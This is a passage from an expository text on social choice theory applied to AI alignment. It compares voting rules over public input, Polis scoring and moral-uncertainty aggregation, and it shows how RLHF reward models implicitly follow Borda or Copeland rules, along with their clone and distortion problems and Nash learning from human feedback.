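| Ranking | Group 1 (60 people) | Group 2 (20 people) | Group 3 (20 people) | Total |
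|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 40 | 4 | 4 | 48 |
| Y, X, Z | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Y, Z, X | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Z, Y, X | 12 | 11 | 11 | 34 |

Each of the three policies wins under at least one rule.

| Rule | Count | Policy chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | X 48, Z 34, Y 18 | X, refuse |
| Instant runoff | Y goes out, then X beats Z by 56 to 44 | X, refuse |
| One vote per group | Group 1 chooses X, groups 2 and 3 choose Z | Z, help fully |
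| Borda count | Y 118, X 104, Z 78 | Y, help with limits |
| Head to head | Y beats X by 52 to 48 and Z by 66 to 34 | Y, help with limits |

Y has the best claim to be chosen if everyone counts equally and the system must have a single policy. A majority prefers it to each alternative, and nobody ranks it last. The policies range from less help to more, and Y is the median voter's choice. But its lead over X is small. If three people switched from preferring Y to preferring X, X would beat both other policies.

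X's 48 first choices are a weak argument for refusing, since the other 52 people would rather the system helped with limits. A stronger argument is that some mistakes are worse than others. If a harmful answer could injure people who had no vote, the company might require a two-thirds majority before the system helps, and 52 votes would not be enough. As with a jury, a rule like this needs a good reason to favour the default, which here is refusing, because refusing can also harm people, such as a patient who needed the answer.

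If each group gets one vote, Z wins, although 56 of the 100 people rank it last. That result could be defensible if the groups were countries that would join only as equals, or if the requests mostly concerned groups 2 and 3, for example because they asked about a disease common there. Even in those groups, nine people in 20 prefer Y to Z. If votes were weighted by population, group 1 would decide everything and X would win, but Z would still win with Penrose's square-root weights.

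The company could instead build several systems, an option that Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) discuss in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. If group 1 got X and the other two got Z, 62 people would have their first choice, compared with at most 48 under a single policy. This would work well for matters of taste but badly for risky requests, because a refusal in one country protects nobody if a neighbouring country's system gives the answer.

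### Asking the public

Several groups of researchers and companies have asked people what an AI system should do. Their methods differ at every step.

| Exercise | Participants | Ballot | Combining rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine voting system | 1,303,778 visitors to a website | Choices between two crash outcomes | Average of all the voters' models |
| 412 Food Rescue | 23 donors, recipients, volunteers and employees | Choices between two possible recipients of food | Borda count of predicted rankings |
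| Collective Constitutional AI | About 1,000 Americans | Agree, disagree or pass on short statements | A score for agreement across opinion groups |
| OpenAI's collective alignment | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Rankings of four responses | None; OpenAI's reviewers decided |

The Moral Machine website showed visitors a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and asked which of two groups it should spare. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18,254,285 of these choices to build a program that decides such cases. They described each outcome by 23 features, such as the number of people and whether they were crossing legally. For each voter, they estimated a list of weights *β* such that *β* · *x* is the voter's typical score for an outcome with features *x*. They then averaged the weights of all 1.3 million voters.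 In a new case, the program picks the outcome that scores highest under the average weights.

Noothigattu and colleagues proved that that outcome is a winner under plurality, the Borda count, Copeland's method and many other rules. This agreement is guaranteed only after the averaging, which has already settled the voters' disagreements by replacing their separate weights with a single set. Suppose 70 voters score A one point above B, and 30 score B three points above A. The average favours B by 0.2 points, although under the model's assumptions about random variation A would win a vote by about 59 to 41.

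Such conflicts were apparently rare in the real data. In a test on 3,000 cases, the averaged model agreed with a Borda count of voters' predicted rankings 98.2 percent of the time with two options and 95.1 percent with ten. The test does not show that the predictions were right. Each voter had made only about 14 choices, and in a simulation with 20 voters, the correct winner was found only 84.3 percent of the time even when each voter made 30 choices. Errors may cancel out among a million voters, but only if the voters don't share them.

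412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, used a similar method, but only to advise its staff on who should receive donated food. It had far fewer voters, but they knew the subject, and many answered up to 100 questions. Models of these voters predicted their choices with about 90 percent accuracy. Procaccia (2026), in *Social Choice and AI*, gives a reason to combine such predictions with the Borda count: if two options' true scores are far enough apart, prediction errors are unlikely to reverse their order. One participant called the program "certainly more fair than somebody sitting at a desk".

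The other two exercises concerned chatbots. Anthropic trains its models partly on a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to draft one from public input. About 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the adult population, voted on short statements and could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes on 1,127 statements. The researchers selected statements with broad agreement, merged similar ones and reworded them for training. About half the ideas in the public's constitution matched Anthropic's own. A model trained on the public version did about as well on tests of language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's, and showed less social bias. The model was built for research, but Anthropic later added a principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude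 3 models.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. Participants ranked four responses to each of five to 20 prompts and explained their choices, without reading the document. OpenAI then had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time, and disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 percent is not an independent measure of public support, because OpenAI chose the prompts and responses and had already trained the model on data about human preferences.

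OpenAI's researchers and models turned the disagreements into proposed changes. Internal reviewers then adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on principle or because they weren't feasible. Nobody asked the participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant. The 2025 study was closer to a consultation, since no number of votes could have forced a change, although OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents collective alignment as a way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves. OpenAI had reasons for caution, because participants judged one conversation at a time and couldn't see risks such as mass political manipulation, but it is still responsible for the final decisions it made.

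### Rewarding agreement across groups

Anthropic's exercise ran on Polis, an online tool that sorts participants into opinion groups by finding people who vote alike. It then scores each statement. If *S* people in a group responded to the statement and *A* of them agreed, the group contributes the factor

(*A* + 1) / (*S* + 2)

and the statement's score is the product of the factors for all the groups. Each factor is close to the share of the group that agreed. The added 1 and 2 pull it towards one half when few people have responded.

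Multiplying the factors rewards agreement across groups. If 60 percent of each of two large groups agree with a statement, it scores about 0.36. If 95 percent of one group and 10 percent of the other agree, it scores only about 0.1, even if the first group is nine times as large and 86.5 percent of all participants therefore agree.

The formula resembles a district count with one vote per group, because a small group has as much weight as a large one. But a district count records only which side won each group. If two groups narrowly accept a statement and a third unanimously rejects it, the statement passes a district count by 2 to 1. Polis gives the same statement a score close to zero, so any group can almost veto a statement.

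The result for the 100 ballots depends on which policies people are willing to agree with. Suppose Polis found the same three groups and scored each policy as a statement.

| Score | X, refuse | Y, help with limits | Z, help fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| People agree only with their first choice | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| People also agree with their second choice | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.13 |

If people reject every policy but their favourite, Z wins under the formula, as it does under the district count. If they also accept a second choice, Y wins by a wide margin.

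The result also depends on how voters are grouped, which Polis bases on their votes instead of a map. Suppose 90 percent of one group and 50 percent of another accept statement A, while 60 and 70 percent accept statement B. A leads with a score of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 to B's 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. If the program splits the second group into two groups with the same acceptance rates, A's score falls to 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.225 and B's to 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.294, so B leads even though no vote has changed.

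A rule like this also favours principles that people already share. In Anthropic's exercise, the two opinion groups disagreed about whether an AI system should put the common good above individual liberty, so neither side's statement entered the constitution. OpenAI's study also focused on preferences that participants shared. When principles have broad support, voting on them one by one is less likely to produce a package that most people reject. But the designers then have to decide the contested questions, where a public vote would have made the most difference.

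### Moral theories as voters

Moral theories can also be the voters. In 2016 the philosopher William MacAskill proposed that a person who is unsure which moral theory is true could treat each theory as a voter, weighted by the person's confidence in it. He was addressing the problem that some theories only rank options, and that there may be no common unit for comparing how much is at stake according to different theories.

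Suppose a designer has 45 percent confidence in a theory that forbids contributing to harm and ranks the three policies X, Y, Z. She has 30 percent confidence in a theory about overall welfare that ranks them Y, Z, X, and 25 percent in one about personal freedom that ranks them Z, Y, X. If she followed only the most likely theory, the system would adopt X and refuse. A Borda count weighted by her confidence gives Y 130 points, X 90 and Z 80, so the system would adopt Y and help with limits.

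MacAskill favours the Borda count. One of his reasons is that becoming more confident in a theory should never count against the option it ranks first. Condorcet methods can break this condition for the same reason that they can leave voters better off staying at home. Some of the usual objections to the Borda count are weaker here. For example, strategic voters can bury a rival by ranking it falsely low, but theories don't vote strategically. Similar options can still distort the result, so MacAskill adds a correction to ensure that splitting an option into several versions doesn't give it more weight.

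The method does not specify where the confidence levels should come from. If they are the designer's own, her moral views still determine what the system does. If they come from a survey, the method becomes a vote on theories that most people have never studied.

Conitzer and colleagues sketch a way to combine people's votes with principles. Participants would rank responses and say how well each one satisfied the principles on a fixed list. The AI system would learn to rate responses by each principle separately, then learn from the participants how to combine the ratings.

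Asking voters to rate each principle separately would partly meet an objection from Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*. They distinguish between combining moral considerations, combining uncertain judgements and combining different people's views, and argue that the last cannot replace the other two. Someone who ranks "refuse" above "help fully" has already weighed harm against freedom, but her ballot records only the result. A total of thousands of such ballots still depends on moral reasoning that none of them shows. Separate ratings would show some of that reasoning, although somebody would still have to write the list of principles.

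### Manipulation

People can misrepresent their views when voting on an AI system's values, just as they can in an election. Under the Borda count, Y wins the 100-person example if everyone votes honestly. If between 15 and 25 of the 48 people who favour X moved Y below Z, X would win. If 27 or more did so, Z, their last choice, would win. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022), which builds on the Moral Machine system, finds that many well-known rules give good results but very few resist manipulation.

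Whoever writes the options also influences the result. If the company offered two wordings of a refusal and X's supporters split evenly between them, each would get 24 first choices and Z would win under plurality with 34. Conitzer and colleagues expect near-duplicates to be common among chatbot responses. This is a reason to prefer a rule with independence of clones, such as instant runoff, under which refusal would still win.

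Seth Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, points out that people can also manipulate standing (whose values count) and measurement (how those values are identified). A designer could count only allies' values or ask loaded questions. People outside the project could change society itself. In his most extreme example, someone kills everyone who holds rival values, and an AI system that counts only living people's values then adopts the killer's.

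The choice of rule can reduce some kinds of manipulation. Conitzer and colleagues point out that some rules give nobody a reason to vote from several accounts, which matters online, and median ratings are less sensitive to exaggeration than averages. Neither stops someone from changing what people believe. Baum thinks designers need a separate ethical standard for judging such influence, because good arguments change people's values too and a vote cannot show which changes were legitimate. He is right that no voting rule can supply that standard. But elections have the same problem, and countries deal with it through laws against bribery and intimidation instead of giving up on voting.

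### When the majority is wrong

A majority can also be sincere and mistaken. If many people have cruel preferences, a system that follows those preferences will be cruel. Seth Baum notes that anyone who defends voting on the grounds that crowds are wise needs a standard of wisdom that doesn't come from the crowd.

Conitzer and colleagues argue that diverse participants are less likely to overlook something important, and that votes can improve accuracy on factual questions. As with Condorcet's juries, the gain in accuracy depends on the participants not sharing the same errors. They also suggest that a developer might give more weight to experienced evaluators. This is reasonable for a medical question, but harder to justify when the question is whether patients should be free to take risks.

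Persistent minorities are another concern, which *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) raises about the Moral Machine system. Suppose 30 percent of voters share one set of weights, 70 percent share another, and both groups feel equally strongly. If the two sets are unrelated and the dilemmas vary evenly in every direction, the averaged weights produce the minority's preferred choice in about 26 percent of the cases where the groups disagree. If the two sets are nearly opposite, at an angle of 150 degrees, the share falls to about 13 percent. Averaging therefore helps a minority less as its disagreement with the majority grows. A separate majority vote on every case would be worse for the minority, because it would lose every time the groups disagreed.

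### Values, preferences and rights

Even when ballots accurately record what people prefer, those preferences may be a poor guide to what is good for them. People who have adapted to poverty may ask for little, and a user may prefer flattery to the truth. Some people also hold values they refuse to compromise on. If one person believes that nobody may ever pollute heavily and another believes that nobody may ever restrict how people drive, measuring how strongly each holds that belief cannot settle their dispute.

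The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that AI systems should follow values rather than preferences alone. He argued that designers need principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, and that they don't have to find the true moral theory first. Voting is one way to look for such principles. Another is to find principles that people from different traditions already endorse for their own reasons, such as basic human rights. A third is to ask what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) similarly describes the task as finding fair principles for including the different values people hold.

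Gabriel's approach allows some questions to be excluded from the vote. The Moral Machine asked visitors to choose between men and women, old and young, and athletic and large people, so the value its averaged weights assign to a life can depend on these features. But in 2017 a German government ethics commission ruled out any distinction by age, sex or physical condition in unavoidable accidents. A majority vote on a website could not make such a distinction fair to the people it would sacrifice. Noothigattu and colleagues' design can accommodate this kind of limit, because the program uses voting only when legal constraints do not settle the case.

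Someone still has to decide which rights to protect, and Seth Baum's three questions apply to that decision too. A list of protected rights can also make its writers' mistakes hard to correct, as constitutions have done. The writers can reduce that danger by keeping the list short, publishing their reasons and letting a large majority amend it. They could then use an ordinary vote for the questions where losing doesn't wrong anyone, such as how formal a chatbot should be.

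## The voting rule inside preference training

Developers usually shape most of a chatbot's habits, including its formality, by showing people pairs of responses, asking which is better, and training the AI system on the answers, rather than by holding a vote. People often disagree, and the usual training method settles their disagreements in a way that comes close to a Borda count, whether or not its designers intended it.

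### From comparisons to rewards

The method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), and it has three steps.

1. People compare responses. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. If she ranks four responses instead, developers often split her ranking into six pairs.
2. Developers fit a *reward model*, which gives each response a score called its reward. Responses that people prefer should get higher rewards.
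3. Developers train the AI system to produce responses with high rewards, with a penalty for drifting far from the model they started with.

The second step normally uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends on the difference between their rewards:

P(*y* beats *z*) = σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*t*))

Equal rewards give a chance of 50 percent, and a lead of two points gives 88 percent. Developers look for the rewards that make people's actual choices most likely. In practice they add up a cost, or *loss*, over all the comparisons and make the total as small as possible. The loss for one comparison is

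log(1 + exp(*r*(loser) − *r*(winner)))

This is 0.69 if the two rewards are equal, 0.13 if the winner leads by two points and 2.13 if it trails by two.

The model uses a single set of rewards for everyone. If 52 people prefer Y and 48 prefer X, it treats all 100 as sharing the same values and choosing with some random error. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call the person these rewards describe a "mythical user". Assuming shared values may be a fair simplification when people are judging whether a summary is accurate, but it poorly describes people who disagree about when a chatbot should refuse.

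### Why the rewards follow the Borda count

Suppose that developers know what share of people prefers each response in every possible pair, and that each response's reward can take any value. The Bradley–Terry rewards then rank the responses by their average share of the vote against responses drawn from the same source as the comparisons. If every response is equally likely to be drawn, this ranking is the same as the Borda count's. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* gives a short proof.

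1. At the lowest possible loss, a tiny change in the reward of a response *y* makes no difference to the total. Setting the derivative to zero gives

   average over *z* of σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)) = average over *z* of P(*y* beats *z*)

For every response *y*, the average vote share that the model predicts equals the actual average share, counting a response as tying with itself. The predicted share is *f*(*r*(*y*)), where *r* is the reward and *f*(*t*) is the average over *z* of σ(*t* − *r*(*z*)). Since σ always rises, *f* rises with *t*. Because *f* is the same function for every response, a response with a higher average share must have a higher reward.

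In 1929, Ernst Zermelo found the equation in step 1 while working out how to rate the players in a tournament. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry found it again in 1952. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell later pointed out what it means for RLHF.

The 100 people in the last section ranked three policies for risky requests: refuse (X), help with limits (Y) and help fully (Z). If the policies were three responses to one prompt, the fitted rewards would be 0.54 for Y, 0.35 for X and 0 for Z.

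| Contest | Actual votes | Votes predicted from the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Y against X | 52–48 | 54.7–45.3 |
| X against Z | 56–44 | 58.7–41.3 |
| Y against Z | 66–34 | 63.3–36.7 |

The model's predictions are slightly off in all three contests, but the totals are right. Each candidate's predicted votes add up to their Borda total, which is 118 for Y, 104 for X and 78 for Z.

The third step can turn a small lead in reward into a large lead in behaviour. In the ideal case, a response's share of the trained system's output is proportional to its share before training multiplied by exp(*c* × reward), where a larger *c* means harder training. If the three responses started with equal shares and *c* were 10, the trained system would produce Y 87 percent of the time, X 13 percent and Z almost never, although Y beat X by only four votes. But if the starting shares were 5 percent for Y, 60 for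 X and 35 for Z, the same training would still leave X ahead of Y, by 63 percent to 35.

Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative to RLHF, trains the system on the comparisons without a separate reward model. In the analysis by Gölz and colleagues, the two methods are equivalent, so both use the same voting rule.

### What majority labels change

Some developers ask several annotators about each pair and keep only the majority's answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports that many prominent systems used such labels, with the minority's answers discarded as noise.

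This changes the voting rule. A vote of 52 to 48 now enters the data as 100 to 0, so a response's average share is simply the fraction of its contests that it wins. The same proof then ranks the responses by number of wins, which is Copeland's rule. (A response that never loses would get an infinite reward, so developers need a penalty on large rewards. The penalty doesn't change the order.)

With the 100 people, Y wins two contests, X wins one and Z wins none, so both kinds of label give the same ranking. They give different rankings for the 55 ballots from the first section. If the five candidates were responses, training on individual votes would give the highest reward to D, the Borda winner, while training on majority labels would give it to E, who wins every contest. Switching to majority labels, which developers may see as a way to clean the data, would therefore change which response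 the system learns to give.

Developers could also choose the rule deliberately. *Differential Voting* (2026) constructs losses whose ideal minimum corresponds to Copeland's or Kemeny's rule. It describes the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss as a form of majority voting, which is correct when there are only two responses. With more than two, each response's single reward has to fit all of its contests at once, so D can end up above E even though a majority prefers E.

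### Copied responses

The Borda count is sensitive to clones, and preference training has the same weakness. Suppose the data also include X′, a slightly worse version of the refusal, which all 100 people rank directly below X.

| Borda points | X | X′ | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the copy | 104 | – | 118 | 78 |
| With the copy | 204 | 104 | 170 | 122 |

X now gets the highest reward, so the system learns to refuse, although nobody has changed their mind about X, Y or Z. Majority labels would have kept Y first, because a majority prefers Y to each version of X.

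People would probably divide more evenly between two real near-identical refusals, and X overtakes Y only if at least 67 of the 100 prefer X to the copy. But a copy can change the winner even when people are evenly split between it and the original. Suppose we add a copy of B to the 55 ballots, and everyone ranks it next to B. D gets 29 more points for beating the copy and E gets 33, so E passes D by 167 to 165, whichever version of B people prefer.

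Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer by rewording it or reordering its points. The number of versions in the data depends largely on how developers sampled the responses, which has little to do with what people want.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that standard training lacks a property they call robustness to approximate clones. A method has this property if the change in rewards from adding a response shrinks to zero as that response gets closer to an existing one. They also found a method that has it. The method treats every possible response as a point in a space where similar responses lie close together. It gives each response in the data a weight *w*, equal to the fraction of the space nearer to it than to any other response in the data.

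In one of the paper's examples, the space of responses is a square, and three responses at its corners have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth response very near the last one gives that pair a combined weight of 0.42, while the weights of the other two fall slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The new loss function multiplies each comparison's loss term by the weights of both responses, *w*(*y*) × *w*(*z*), so a group of similar responses counts for little more than one response. On the 55 ballots, giving B and its copy half of B's weight each would put D back in first place.

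The result depends on the choice of space and how distance is measured in it. Two refusals may be close in wording even though one is polite and the other insulting. The proof also assumes that people's values change only gradually from one response to the next and that their choices are partly random, so that they split almost evenly between near-copies. X and X′ don't produce that split, because all 100 people prefer X. If X and X′ share the weight that X used to have, X's average share is 60 percent and Y's is 56, so X still wins.

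The theorem also requires many comparisons between every pair of responses. In practice, a language model often writes new responses for each comparison, so a response may appear only once. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses and comparing the groups.

Procaccia and colleagues tested their method on trained reward models, using the prompt "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Only one of the two sets of comparisons included extra near-copies. With standard training, adding the copies changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art. With the weighted loss, the average rewards for the three topics stayed roughly the same. The experiment used a single prompt and no human annotators, and they note that ordinary descriptions of Paris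 might not fall into such distinct groups. It shows that the problem can still occur in a neural network trained on limited data, but not how common it is.

### When everyone prefers the other response

So far every response has had its own reward, which developers could set freely. A real reward model must also score responses that nobody has compared, so it calculates rewards from features of the text. The Borda count otherwise guarantees that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response ranks higher, but calculating rewards from features can break this guarantee.

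*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves this for linear reward models, in which the reward is a weighted sum of features. The simplest illustration comes from *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) and needs only one person. The numbers below follow its pattern. The person gives the first feature a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 1.

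| Response | First feature | Second feature | Value to the person | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 | −0.01 |

The only person in the data prefers A to C and C to B. Suppose the developers require the squares of the reward model's two weights to add up to 1. A differs greatly from B and C on the first feature, while B and C hardly differ at all. Putting almost all the weight on the first feature therefore gives the lowest loss, but it also gives C a lower reward than B, contrary to her preference.

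With more than one person, no explicit limit on the weights is necessary, because disagreement keeps them small. If people disagree about a comparison, a large difference in reward increases the loss whichever response it favors. Ge and colleagues built a case with six responses and two camps that agree about only one pair. The fitted model follows the disputed comparisons and gets the unanimous one wrong. Their proof covers the Bradley–Terry loss and many others.

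Majority labels don't solve the problem, because Ge and colleagues showed that any linear rule that uses only the majority's answers can also override a unanimous preference. They found a rule, based on Copeland's, that never overrides a unanimous preference and that agrees with the majority on every pair whenever a linear reward model can. To use it, developers would have to replace the usual loss with a different kind of calculation.

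Hollender and Kraiczy argue that this matters even though thousands of annotators will seldom all agree, because the voters can be principles instead of people. If developers compare responses by helpfulness and by harmlessness, the two principles will often favour the same response, yet a reward model could still give the higher reward to one that is less helpful and more toxic.

They also checked whether a more flexible reward model would help, and found that the failure can still occur when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and weights of limited size. Changing the data can help. If the differences between compared responses point equally in all directions and all have the same length, a linear model trained with the usual kind of loss respects unanimous preferences, under some further assumptions,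 though it can still contradict the majority. In the example above, the lengths are very unequal, with the difference between A and B about 70 times as long as the difference between C and B. No real data set is perfectly regular, but developers decide which responses people compare, so they could make their data more regular without changing how they train.

### The loss of average satisfaction

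*Distortion* measures how much value a voting rule can lose by ignoring how much people care. Suppose each response is worth between 0 and 1 to each user. Distortion is the average value of the best possible system divided by the average value of the system the method produces, in the worst case over all populations of users. A distortion of 1 would be perfect, and a distortion of 2 means the method might deliver only half the possible value.

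Gölz and colleagues assumed that each user chooses between responses according to a Bradley–Terry model of her own:

P(user prefers *x* to *y*) = σ(*β* × (*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)))

Here *u* is the value of a response to that user, and a larger *β* means the user chooses less randomly. If a user picks a worthless response over a perfect one 1 percent of the time, *β* is about 4.6.

Some loss is unavoidable if each user makes only one comparison. Suppose response A is worth 1 to a first group of about 10 percent of users and nothing to a second group, everyone else. Every other response is worth nothing to the first group and 0.05 to the second. The first group chooses A 99 percent of the time, and the second rejects it about 56 percent of the time, so A ties with every other response. Since the others also tie with one another, nothing in the data distinguishes A, even though its average value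 is about 0.105 and theirs is about 0.045. More data of the same kind wouldn't help. Procaccia and colleagues similarly proved that even with just two annotators and two responses, no method can always recover the average reward, however many comparisons it has.

### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash learning from human feedback* uses no rewards and instead aims for a system whose responses people prefer at least half the time to those of any other system. If there is no limit on how much training can change the system, the target is a maximal lottery over the possible responses. In practice, developers approach this target through self-play, which means training the system against versions of itself.

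For the 100 people, the target is Y every time, because Y beats both alternatives. Adding the copy X′ doesn't change that. If the votes formed a cycle like the one among the 39 voters, the trained system would mix the three responses in fixed proportions. A maximal lottery is safe from exact copies, but *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* points out that a near-copy can change it, however similar the two responses are.

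Gölz and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee a lower distortion than Nash learning when each user makes one comparison. The upper bound has a short proof. Let *L* = ¼ be the slope of σ at zero and *ℓ* = (σ(*β*) − ½)/*β* its average slope between zero and *β*. Because σ flattens out as it rises, the share of users who prefer *x* to *y* satisfies

P(*x* beats *y*) − ½ ≤ *β* × (*L* × average value of *x* − *ℓ* × average value of *y*)

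Let *x* come from the Nash system and *y* from the best possible system. The Nash system wins at least half of these comparisons, so the left side is not negative. The best system's average value is therefore at most *L*/*ℓ* times that of the Nash system, where

*L*/*ℓ* = (*β*/2) × (1 + e⁻ᵝ)/(1 − e⁻ᵝ)

With *β* at 4.6 this is about 2.34, so Nash learning guarantees at least 43 percent of the best possible average. The proof for the Borda count uses the inequality twice, which squares this number to about 5.5 and guarantees only 18 percent. The true worst case for the Borda count lies between 18 and 43 percent.

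| Worst-case distortion for large *β* | RLHF | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on how far training moves the system | between about *β* and a multiple of *β*² | about *β*/2 |
| The system must stay close to where it started | can grow exponentially with *β* | about *β*/2 |
| The same, with the two responses in a pair not drawn independently | no upper limit | about *β*/2 |

The second row is the realistic one because developers penalise drift. The following example, adapted from Gölz and colleagues, shows how RLHF goes wrong, again with *β* = 4.6.

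| Response | Value to 4% of users | Value to 96% of users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.04 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.96 |

The starting system answers with A or B equally often and almost never with C, and it has to stay close to that, so the choice is effectively between A and B. But 99 percent of the responses sampled for the comparisons are C. B beats C 4.9 percent of the time and A beats C 4.6 percent of the time, so B gets a slightly higher reward. RLHF therefore moves the system towards B, even though A is worth five times as much as B on average and would beat it 70 percent of the time. Nash learning compares A with B directly and moves the system towards A.

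This example depends on a large mismatch between the responses people compared and those the system normally gives. Developers often collect comparisons of the system's own responses, which makes such a mismatch less likely. Gölz and colleagues do not establish how badly RLHF can do when the two match exactly. The known lower limit in that case is about *β*, still twice the figure for Nash learning.

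A high average can also be unfair. A response worth 0.6 to everyone has the same average as one worth 0.9 to half the users and 0.3 to the rest, and distortion treats them as equally good. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes research showing that slightly richer data would let developers pursue other goals. Under certain assumptions about the structure of people's values, two comparisons from each person are enough to work out how those values are distributed. How long an annotator takes to answer may also indicate how strongly she feels.

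### How closely real systems fit the theory

The Borda theorem describes an ideal that no large reward model reaches. Developers have comparisons for a tiny fraction of possible responses, and the model estimates the rest from shared features. The annotators are a small group, and some label far more pairs than others, which in effect gives them more votes. "Borda count" is still a good description of what the loss rewards, but adding up points can't be expected to predict a chatbot's answer to a particular question.

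Chatbot leaderboards fit the theory better. Chatbot Arena shows users two responses from unnamed models, asks which they prefer, and ranks the models with a Bradley–Terry fit. Each model has its own score and takes part in many comparisons, as the theorem requires. But the site shows new and highly ranked models more often, so the pairs are not a random sample. Gölz and colleagues warn that for some ways of choosing pairs, there is no limit to how much less useful the top model could be than another on the list.

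The distortion figures are also worst cases, so they don't show how much satisfaction is lost with ordinary users. Measuring that loss requires data on real preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of combining people's preferences, using real judgements about chatbot responses, kidney allocation, food donations and trolley problems. The methods include maximising average welfare, maximising it with a cap on the harm to any person or group, and following one randomly chosen person. The paper represents each person's values as a weighted sum of features, which is also one of the theory's main simplifications.

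Their work also shows that the voting rule depends on how the finished system uses its rewards. A system that always gives the response with the highest reward follows something like the Borda count. A system could instead choose between two responses with the probabilities that the fitted model predicts. Its average effect on users is then the same as drawing one annotator at random and following her preferences, as long as people answer consistently and each person provides the same share of the labels on every kind of question. A random draw doesn't favour compromises, so developers who want a compromise like Y would then need a different rule.
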